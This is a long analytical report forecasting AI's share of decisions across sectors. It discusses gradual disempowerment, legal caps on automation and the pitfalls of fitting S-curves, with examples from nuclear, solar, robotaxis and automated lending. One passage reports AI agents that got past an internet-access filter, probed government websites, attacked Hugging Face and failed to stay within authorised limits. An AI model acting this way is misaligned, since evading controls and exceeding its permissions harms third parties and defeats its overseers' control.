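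All five also wrote that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. This is a recommendation, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on delegation. The AI 2027 forecasters add that handing over important decisions might make sense once there is rigorous evidence that AI systems are safe.

### Why delegation could become nearly complete

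Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They describe four incentives in the economy that would push companies toward AI:

- **Competition.** Companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to companies that give AI more authority, because AI eventually makes better and faster decisions.
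- **Scale.** A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training.
- **Regulation.** Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but not for AI.
- **Expectations.** If companies and workers expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it. A country that trains fewer radiologists for this reason will later need the AI.

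The last incentive creates a feedback loop, because expecting delegation helps bring it about. Kulveit and colleagues describe another loop, which could raise the ceiling on delegation. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass or keep laws that protect human roles.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. In their account, people then lose the skills they would need to take decisions back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each step is a small decision that saves time or money.

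Neither paper estimates how fast this would happen, so they give a forecaster mechanisms but no numbers. The argument also depends on two testable premises: that organisations that delegate outcompete those that don't, and that dependence on AI is hard to undo.

### Do the organisations that delegate win?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless car companies, which offers a partial test of whether safety affects how companies fare. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for lax safety. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause these results.

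Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages, including a rich parent company. The comparison also suggests that caution delays delegation without limiting how far it eventually goes, because Waymo tested for longer but then removed the driver. Waymo was careful and won the race to delegate, which is consistent with the idea that companies that never delegate will lose.

In social media, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and that neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain them. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace harm to a product. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is clear which company built it, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to users.

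In critical sectors, competition should speed up delegation most where harm is hard to trace or falls on someone other than the organisation that delegated. Consumer credit may be one such sector, because an applicant whom software wrongly refuses rarely learns of the mistake. In aviation, at the other extreme, regulators can penalise companies that fail to meet safety standards, and they have applied the existing standards to AI instead of lowering them.

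Competition is weak or absent in some critical sectors. A tax office has no rivals, and a company that runs a regional power grid usually has none either. Budget cuts might push them toward AI, but an office that refuses to delegate won't go out of business. Forecasters therefore have little reason to assume that competition will make delegation fast in much of government and energy.

The premise looks strongest in defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators, and failing to adopt it may look irresponsible. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can also harm the country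 that uses it. But a country can't rely on a regulator to restrain its enemies the way an airline can rely on one to restrain its competitors. If competition between armed forces is as strong as this paper suggests, the earlier illustration of six sectors could be wrong to have defence reach 50% last.

Experts take competition seriously as a source of AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who placed finance and national security among the sectors most exposed to AI risks. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks, and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming no additional safeguards. But they were rating a race among AI developers and states to build and deploy AI, so their answers don't show whether a hospital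 that delegates decisions to AI will outperform one that doesn't.

### How hard it is to take decisions back

The premise that dependence grows has some support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the mental abilities people need to oversee it. They recommend designing AI agents and workplaces to keep those abilities in use. As a position paper, it gives a reason to expect skills to fade but no rate that a forecaster could use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests adding some deliberate effort to the approval process so that people's authority doesn't become nominal.

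Dependence alone doesn't make delegation permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and goals. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. An airline whose pilots rarely fly by hand depends on its autopilots, but its managers can still order more manual flying.

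OpenAI recently took authority back from its AI systems. On 20 September 2026, one of its AI agents got past a filter on internet access during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as software that lets a model act outside the conversation. The Press Trust of India gave this account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), but the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

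OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The problems behind the pause also had a commercial cost. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Such a reversal can be short, as an earlier pause shows. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it started that run on 28 August. The wider pause followed less than a month later.

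These pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible to take authority back, since OpenAI did so while competing with several rivals. They are weaker evidence about hospitals or power grids. OpenAI's agents had held authority only briefly, and its researchers still knew how to work without them, whereas a hospital that had let software manage its beds for 15 years might have nobody left who could do the job. The pause also covered only OpenAI's most capable models, so the company could presumably go on using older ones.

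If an organisation switches its AI systems off and later restores them with the same authority, the forecast crossing date moves back by the length of the pause. The delay is longer if the organisation has to rebuild trust from a lower level. In the 11-year example, if AI's share falls from 30% to 20%, regaining the lost share takes 2.7 years in addition to the pause.

Some sectors routinely reverse delegation for short periods. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, American regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Automated trading resumes after a few minutes. Such rules barely lower AI's share of decisions, and may raise it in the long run by making delegation safer.

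### What the law reserves for people

A law can limit AI's share of decisions only if it requires a person to make some of them. Many laws that mention human oversight require less than that. The rules below differ in whether they require a person to decide.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No significant decisions about individuals by software alone, with three exceptions | A cap, but only outside the exceptions |
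| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems and override them | No general cap |
| Directive 3000.09 (US Department of Defense) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | No fixed cap |
| Senate Bill 1120 (California) | A licensed professional must decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary | A cap on refusals; none on approvals |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

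Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human review satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But the article has wide exceptions and covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to switching a power line or ordering hospital supplies.

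The cap may also loosen. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the law that changed the AI Act's dates. Britain went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

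Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. High-risk uses include credit scoring, benefits decisions and safety components of critical infrastructure. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest to this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore comply with Article 14 while software decided every loan, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit this.

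These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay could raise or lower AI's share of decisions. Companies have longer to deploy systems without meeting the duties, but cautious ones may wait until they know exactly what compliance involves. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems.

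The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's **Directive 3000.09** requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but some systems are exempt, including certain defensive ones that people supervise. In the model, these requirements mainly delay delegation. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

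Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers the kind of decision at issue in the Cigna case. Health insurers in California may use AI to help review requests for treatment, and software can approve them, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. At an insurer that approves 94% of claims, the proportion that Cigna gives for PxDx, a rule like this would let AI make at most 94% of all decisions and none of the refusals. It would hardly affect a forecast for insurance as a whole, but if the professional actually reads the file, it protects the decisions that patients care about most.

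The law regulates many AI decisions but reserves few of them for people. Most high-risk sectors have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and American state legislatures introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues are right that employers pay no social security contributions for software, but they overstate the case when they claim that AI operates in a regulatory vacuum.

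### What each cause does to the date

The table shows the effect of each cause separately on the invented sector, where AI makes 10% of decisions at the start of 2027 and the log-odds of that share rise by 0.20 a year. The effect sizes are also invented. Where AI's share has a ceiling, the growth applies to the ratio of decisions AI makes to decisions it could still take over.

| Cause | Change in the model | AI share reaches 50% |
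|---|---|---|
| None | – | End of 2037 |
| Field trials keep the share at 10% for five years | Delay | End of 2042 |
| Organisations take longer to change how they work | Speed of 0.15 instead of 0.20 | Summer 2041 |
| People keep 20% of decisions | Ceiling of 80% | Spring 2039 |
| People keep 40% of decisions | Ceiling of 60% | Early 2043 |
| People keep 55% of decisions | Ceiling of 45% | Never |
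| Competition and dependence make AI spread faster as its share grows | Speed rises from 0.20 at a 10% share to 0.40 at 50% | Early 2035 |

A ceiling of 80% on the share of decisions delegated to AI delays the point at which AI holds most of them by little more than a year, so forecasters don't need a precise estimate of a ceiling that high. The exact figure matters much more below 60%. A rule that people must make serious decisions would lower the ceiling, but oversight through audits and circuit breakers, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, might not.

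Opposing causes can also cancel out. If a sector has both the 60% ceiling and the rising speed, AI reaches half of the decisions in spring 2038, only a few months later than in a sector with neither. The two sectors would look almost the same on that date, but people would keep at least 40% of decisions in the first, while AI would go on to make nearly all of them in the second.

A legal ceiling on AI's share of decisions only delays an AI majority if a government later removes the ceiling. Suppose the law reserves 55% of decisions for people until parliament repeals it at the start of 2040, when AI makes about 36% of decisions. If the log-odds of AI's overall share then rise by 0.20 a year, the share reaches 50% at the end of 2042, five years later than if the law had never existed. A forecaster who answers "never" because of a law therefore also predicts that no future parliament will repeal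 it.

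## Why early adoption data do not fix the date

A forecaster can hardly determine the ceiling from a few years of early data. Suppose AI makes 2% of a sector's decisions in year 0 and 4% in year 2. A logistic curve that rises to 100% fits both figures exactly, and so does one that levels off at 40%.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
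| 4 | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| 8 | 26.2% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 27.5% |
| 12 | 59.6% | 32.9% |

AI's share crosses 50% in year 11 if its ceiling is 100%, but never does if the ceiling is 40%. In year 4, the two curves are only about a quarter of a percentage point apart, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.7 points for a random sample of 1,000 decisions. Even a perfect measurement in year 4 might not distinguish them, because the earlier figures contain errors too. If the share in year 2 was really 3.94%, the curve with the 100% ceiling would give 7.6% in year 4, the same as the curve with the 40% ceiling.

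The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because it barely affects growth while the share is small. With a ceiling L, the share s rises by k × s × (1 − s/L) a year. At a share of 2%, the last factor is 0.98 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.95 if it is 40%. A slightly higher k, 0.37 instead of 0.36, offsets the difference. The two curves differ clearly by year 8, but by then AI is either three years from a majority or halfway to the 40% ceiling.

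Even this example assumes that the curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-shaped curves that grow exponentially until halfway to the ceiling and only then begin to slow. On such a curve, even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the halfway point would contain no information about the ceiling. Adoption in a hospital could follow a similar curve if the hospital handed over scheduling and ordering without slowing until only medical decisions were left.

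They also simulated an epidemic in a population with two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. Two quite different combinations of immunity and incubation periods produced the same number of cases for 18 days, after which the case counts diverged widely. If the organisations that delegate early differ from the rest as much as those two groups differed from each other, their behaviour is poor evidence about when, or whether, the rest will follow.

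### Estimating the ceiling anyway

Forecasters can let a computer choose the ceiling that best fits the data. Modis and Debecker tested how well this works by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data (Modis 1994, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*). As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence.

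That condition is demanding for a forecast of AI decision-making. If the ceiling is 100%, half of the range is a 50% share, so the rule applies only once AI has reached the threshold being forecast. If the ceiling is 60%, the data are sufficient at a 30% share, but a 20% error would put the estimated ceiling anywhere from 48% to 72%, so the forecaster still couldn't say whether AI would ever make most of the decisions.

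Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, writes that all fitting programs are generally biased this way, and that noisy data make the bias worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, although he notes that this was within the expected error.

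In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured the bias in Bass curve estimates by refitting the curve to data on 12 innovations as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of adopters was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling on adopters was about 5% higher and the estimated strength of copying between adopters was about 10% lower.

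Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from a true Bass curve, to check whether the drift in the real data came from the estimation method or from the Bass curve being wrong for those innovations. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts as before. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate copying by 30%. The bias was larger when data points were fewer or noisier, and when adoption was further from its ceiling. When they tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

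If a sector's true ceiling is 60%, underestimating it by 20% gives 48%, which is less than half, so the forecast changes from a date to "never". The forecast can also change from "never" to a date without anything new happening in the sector. If the average drift in the estimates held while AI's share doubled, a ceiling first estimated at 40% would become 57%.

Adding 20% to every estimated ceiling wouldn't be safe either. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* finds that estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on the skew of the true curve. A forecaster with only early data doesn't know the skew, because it depends on how the later part of the curve compares with the early part.

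Sandberg and colleagues have observed that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level. They suggest treating these estimates as lower bounds unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply as soon as adoption begins. If AI makes 10% of decisions today, a program may well report a ceiling of around 20%. Someone who took that literally would conclude that AI can't reach a majority, even though the estimate reflects only the current level of adoption.

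Their main remedy is outside knowledge of what drives the curve. In one test, they drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The test probably overstates how well the remedy works, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so data with no information would have produced an estimate of exactly 1. Knowing the growth rate also widened the spread of the estimates, from 0.14 to 0.19.

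Knowledge about the ceiling should help more. For AI decision-making, it would have to come from sources such as a count of the decisions the law reserves for people. Even then, a fitted curve holds only while conditions resemble those in the data. Modis argues that a powerful new product from a competitor needn't upset a forecast if competitors launched many such products during the years the data cover. By the same reasoning, the first court ruling against automated loan refusals could upset a forecast of lending decisions, because the data would contain nothing like it.

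### When the question changes

What a survey measures can also change. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use "in any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

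The old question put AI adoption at 10% in September 2025, up from 4.6% at the start of 2024, according to the think tank EIG. The new question put it at about 18% at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), written for the Federal Reserve. Most of the eight-point jump must come from the change in wording, because the old series rose 3.9 points in the year to September, a pace that would add about one point in three months.

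The table shows when half of American businesses would use AI if the log-odds of adoption rose at a constant rate. Any use of AI counts as adoption, so none of the dates is a forecast of when AI would make most decisions.

| Figures behind the rate | Rise in log-odds per year | Half of businesses use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in September 2025 and 18% in December 2025 (across the break) | 2.7 | July 2026 |
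| 4.6% in January 2024 and 19.8% in May 2026 (across the break) | 0.70 | Spring 2028 |
| 4.6% in January 2024 and 10% in September 2025 (old question), applied from 19.8% in May 2026 | 0.49 | Early 2029 |
| 18% in December 2025 and 19.8% in May 2026 (new question) | 0.35 | Spring 2030 |

The steepest line implied that about 35% of businesses would use AI by the start of May 2026, but the Census Bureau found 19.8%. The line from January 2024 to May 2026 is more likely to mislead because the date it gives, 2028, looks plausible. It is still too steep, since seven percentage points of the rise came from new survey wording rather than growth in AI use.

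Using only the new question avoids that error but leaves very few months of data. The two-weekly results varied between 17% and 20%. Starting from 17% in mid-December instead of 18% at the end of the month would move the projected date from spring 2030 to early 2029. In finance and insurance, the figure for early May was 33.9%, and the bureau found no significant change since December. There may have been no growth, or growth too small for the survey to detect.

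Scaling up the old figures to match the new ones doesn't work well either, because the jump differed by industry. According to Allen, it was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so a single national factor would make past AI use look too high in professional services and too low in manufacturing. The bureau also collected no data from 1 October to 13 November 2025 because of the government shutdown, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so any real growth in those weeks is mixed with the effect of the wording. Asking the same businesses both questions for a few months would measure that effect directly.

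Less obvious breaks in the data can look like acceleration. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old series and found that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the data determined where the lines meet. The bureau draws a new sample of businesses every year and, according to its methodology, began using one on 12 August 2024, less than two weeks before the apparent change. Growth in AI use may really have sped up that month, but the switch to a different set of businesses could produce a similar bend.

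Short series can also mislead in the other direction. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described business adoption as "flatlining", partly because its estimate of the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. The estimate was based on the Census survey and weighted by employment. Allen found that the share of businesses using AI had grown by 68% in the year to September. Projections from these two figures would range from AI use disappearing to half of businesses using AI within about three years.

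Switching between surveys creates an even larger break than changing a question. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% with two others from November 2025. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. This last figure is much higher partly because large firms, which employ most workers, are the most likely to use AI. AI adoption had already passed 50% on the executive survey's measure, but was still years from reaching it on the Census measure.

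### From one date to a range

Early data are consistent with many dates, so a forecast should give a range of dates with probabilities. Suppose the forecaster in the 11-year example describes how fast the log-odds rise with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Measuring the share twice, 18 months apart, with random samples of 1,000 decisions would leave about that much uncertainty.

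Dividing the starting gap of 2.197 by each possible speed gives the distribution of the crossing date.

| Chance that AI has reached 50% | Speed | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 6.7 | Autumn 2033 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 8.2 | Early 2035 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 11.0 | End of 2037 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 16.6 | Summer 2043 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 30.6 | Summer 2057 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 61.9 | End of 2088 |

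The median wait is still 11 years, but the 80% range runs from 6.7 to about 31 years. In about 2% of cases, the speed is zero or negative and AI never reaches half.

The range extends much further toward late dates than toward early ones because the wait is inversely proportional to the speed. Raising the speed from 0.20 to 0.30 shortens the wait by less than four years, while lowering it to 0.10 adds 11 years. The effect is larger at lower speeds, where a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 adds 55 years. A forecaster who writes "2037, plus or minus five years" has therefore given too little weight to late dates, even if the uncertainty about the speed is symmetrical.

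This calculation assumes that each sector has one constant speed, which the forecaster doesn't know. If the forecaster knew that the average was 0.20, and the speed varied independently from year to year with the same standard deviation of 0.10, fast and slow years would largely cancel out. The 80% range would be only about 9 to 13 years. Forecasters who run simulations can easily confuse the two assumptions. If they draw a new speed each year when the long-run average is unknown, the result looks far too precise.

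Uncertainty about a constant speed also makes the mean date useless. Speeds just above zero produce enormous waits, so the mean wait over cases that eventually cross is infinite. A forecaster can get a finite mean only by excluding crossings after some cutoff, and the result depends on the cutoff chosen. The mean is about 14 years with a cutoff of 100 years, about 17 with 1,000 and about 20 with 10,000, while the median hardly changes.

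A simulation with a finite number of cases will still produce a mean. Among 10,000 simulated sectors, the slowest one to cross would typically take more than 10,000 years, which alone would add over a year to the average. Cases with a negative speed can also distort the mean, because dividing the gap by a negative speed gives a negative wait. Unless the program records those cases as "never", they pull the mean down, as if AI had taken over long ago.

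Asking for the share in a given year avoids these problems, because a share always lies between 0% and 100%. At the end of 2037, the median share in this example is 50% and the 80% range is 20% to 80%. Planners may also find that range more useful, because it describes how different the sector could look on a date they have to plan for.

### The chance that it never happens

The 2% chance that AI never reaches half of the decisions depends on modeling the speed of adoption with a bell curve that extends below zero. A lognormal distribution allows only positive speeds, so it would reduce that chance to zero. Neither distribution provides evidence about a ceiling on AI's share of decisions, although a ceiling is probably the more likely reason AI would never reach half.

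The forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of a low ceiling separately and combine it with the uncertainty about speed. The next table uses invented chances. For simplicity, the ceiling is either below 50% or at 100%, and the speed follows the same bell curve as before.

| Chance of a ceiling below 50% | AI reaches 50% by the start of 2040 | By the start of 2050 | Never | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
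| 0% | 62% | 85% | 2% | End of 2037 |
| 20% | 50% | 68% | 22% | Early 2040 |
| 40% | 37% | 51% | 41% | Spring 2048 |
| 60% | 25% | 34% | 61% | Never |

With a 20% chance of a low ceiling, the median moves by only two years, but the 80% range runs from the end of 2033 to "never". A forecaster who left out the cases where AI never reaches half and reported the median of the rest would give a date in 2037 in every row. A reader who didn't know those cases were missing would treat a forecast with a 61% chance of "never" as the same as one with a 2% chance.

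More data would mainly improve the estimate of the speed. If the second sample of 1,000 decisions came four years after the first, the standard error of the speed would fall to about 0.03, and with a ceiling of 100%, the 80% range would shrink to roughly 9 to 14 years. The chance of a low ceiling would hardly change, because a share that has only reached 20% fits a ceiling of 45% nearly as well as one of 100%.

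Nobody can check a forecast of "never", so the forecaster should also give the chance that AI hasn't reached half by some fixed date. In the example without a low ceiling, the chance that it hasn't done so by the end of 2100 is about 4%, split almost equally between the chance that it gets there later and the chance that it never does. Few people alive today will be able to check that forecast, but the same distribution gives a 38% chance that AI won't have reached half by the start of 2040, which can be checked much sooner.

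## How past adoption forecasts turned out

Many technology adoption forecasts have passed their target year, so their errors are now measurable. Few were about decision-making, but they used the same components as a forecast of AI's share of decisions, such as a growth curve and a ceiling.

### Nuclear power: too high

The United States had about 52 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 1980, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Earlier forecasts for that year ranged from 40 GW to 151 GW.

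| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 GW | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 GW | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 GW | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 GW | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 GW | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 GW | 2.0 |

The oldest of these forecasts was the most accurate, although forecasts usually improve as the target year gets closer. Planners generally assumed that electricity use would keep doubling about every ten years and that power companies would choose reactors for a growing share of their new plants. A surge of reactor orders in the late 1960s seemed to confirm this. After oil prices rose in 1973–74, electricity use grew much more slowly, and power companies cancelled or delayed many reactors. Surveys of firms that plan to use AI agents have the same weakness as counts of reactor orders, because firms can cancel software projects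 too.

The worldwide error was larger. In 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) projected more than 3,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, about ten times the actual figure. By the end of 2024, the world still had only 377 GW, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. A chart in the IAEA Bulletin (1989) shows five successive versions of the agency's *low* estimate, made between 1980 and 1987, each below the one before.

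Slower growth in electricity use explains much of the error in the capacity forecasts, but it doesn't explain why nuclear power's share of electricity stopped rising. Reactors generated 1.4% of American electricity in 1970 and 9.0% in 1975. A logistic curve through those two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in 1981. The actual share was 11% in 1980 and 19% in 1990, and it has stayed close to 20% since.

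The capacity forecast had the wrong rate, and the forecast of nuclear's share also had the wrong ceiling. That ceiling depended on the country. In France, where a state-owned company built dozens of similar reactors, the nuclear share passed 50% around 1984. Both countries had access to much the same technology, so knowing how well reactors worked was not enough to predict that France would pass 50% and the other would not. AI's share of hospital decisions could differ between countries for similar reasons.

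### Solar power: too low

In the main scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, world solar capacity would reach between 200 and 250 GW in 2030. It passed 250 GW by the end of 2016, about 14 years early, and was nearly 2,000 GW at the end of 2024.

In the IEA's main scenarios, yearly additions of solar capacity stayed roughly level, so total capacity rose in a straight line. Actual additions grew from less than 10 GW in 2009 to more than 400 GW in 2024. Manufacturers cut the price of panels by roughly a fifth each time total production doubled, and lower prices brought in more buyers. The scenarios were too low because they left out this feedback.

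In the IEA's defence, its main scenario in 2009 was meant to show what would happen if governments added no new policies, not to predict what they would do, and many governments did add them. But planners need to know what is likely to happen, and such a scenario is a poor guide to that when policies change often. A forecast of AI delegation that assumes today's laws will stay in force has the same limitation.

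The IEA would also have been badly wrong if it had used an S-shaped curve. According to data from the research group Ember, solar power supplied about 0.15% of the world's electricity in 2010 and 1.1% in 2015. A logistic curve through those figures gives 29% in 2024, when the actual share was about 7%, and passes 50% in 2026.

In the nuclear and solar cases, the log-odds of the share rose more slowly as the share grew, so a curve that assumed a constant rate of increase in the log-odds gave dates much too early. A forecaster whose first figure for AI's share of decisions is below 1%, as Gartner's was, should probably expect the same slowdown, even if nothing caps that share.

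### Self-driving cars: too early

In September 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that a "fully autonomous" fleet would provide most of the company's rides "across the country" within five years, as ITPro's *Lyft founder* reports. He expected all Lyft rides to be autonomous within ten years, according to CNN's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016), and private car ownership to "all but end" in major American cities by 2025.

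Lyft's prediction is close to a forecast of decision share, because whoever drives a car makes the driving decisions. It rested on a timetable for the cars' capabilities. According to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016), Zimmer expected cars that could drive fixed routes in 2017 and cars that could drive changeable routes at under 25 miles an hour in 2018. Engadget noted that he didn't explain exactly how Lyft would reach a majority of rides so quickly.

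The predicted majority did not arrive in 2021. That April, Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving division to a subsidiary of Toyota. Ten years after the forecast, the largest American robotaxi service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Earlier in 2026, it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Tesla, Zoox and Motional also have robotaxi programmes.

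Kollmann reports in *Lyft Stock Hits the Brakes After Q3 Earnings* that Lyft had 273.5 million rides in the third quarter of 2026, or about 21 million a week. That total seems to include bicycle and scooter rides, as well as rides in Canada. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides equal about 2.4% of Lyft's weekly total, but most of them have nothing to do with Lyft, so the autonomous share of Lyft's own rides must be smaller.

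Zimmer was closer on when the technology would arrive than on what share of rides it would provide. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020 and has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, so cars that could drive themselves in some places arrived roughly on his schedule. But his forecast assumed they would provide most rides as soon as they were deployed, which left no time to build a fleet, map hundreds of cities or win permission to operate in them. It also required full autonomy "across the country", a much harder standard than full autonomy in one suburb.

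Some of those obstacles remain in late 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo still can't pick up or drop off passengers at Los Angeles International Airport, and that some San Diego officials have asked the state for more control over where and when robotaxis run. Expansion is also expensive. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though the division also has other businesses.

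Even so, Waymo's weekly paid rides grew roughly tenfold in two years, from about 50,000 in May 2024. If that growth continued, Waymo would match Lyft's current 21 million a week in about 2029. Lyft is now far more cautious than it was in 2016. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that its chief financial officer, Michael Brous, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to scale meaningfully, because of hardware, regulation, operational problems and a public backlash against AI. Lyft has some financial interest in slow adoption, since it earns most of its money from rides with human drivers.

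### Automated loans at Upstart

Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for banks and credit unions, has for several years reported the percentage of loans that are automated. It counts a loan as automated if no one at Upstart is involved from the first request for an interest rate to final funding (or, for car loans, to a signed agreement). The next table compares approximate yearly figures from its reports with a logistic curve through the first two figures.

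| Year | Loans fully automated | Logistic curve through 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53% | 53% |
| 2019 | 66% | 66% |
| 2020 | 70% | 77% |
| 2021 | About 70% | 85% |
| 2022 | About 75% | 91% |
| 2023 | About 87% | 94% |
| 2024 | About 91% | 97% |

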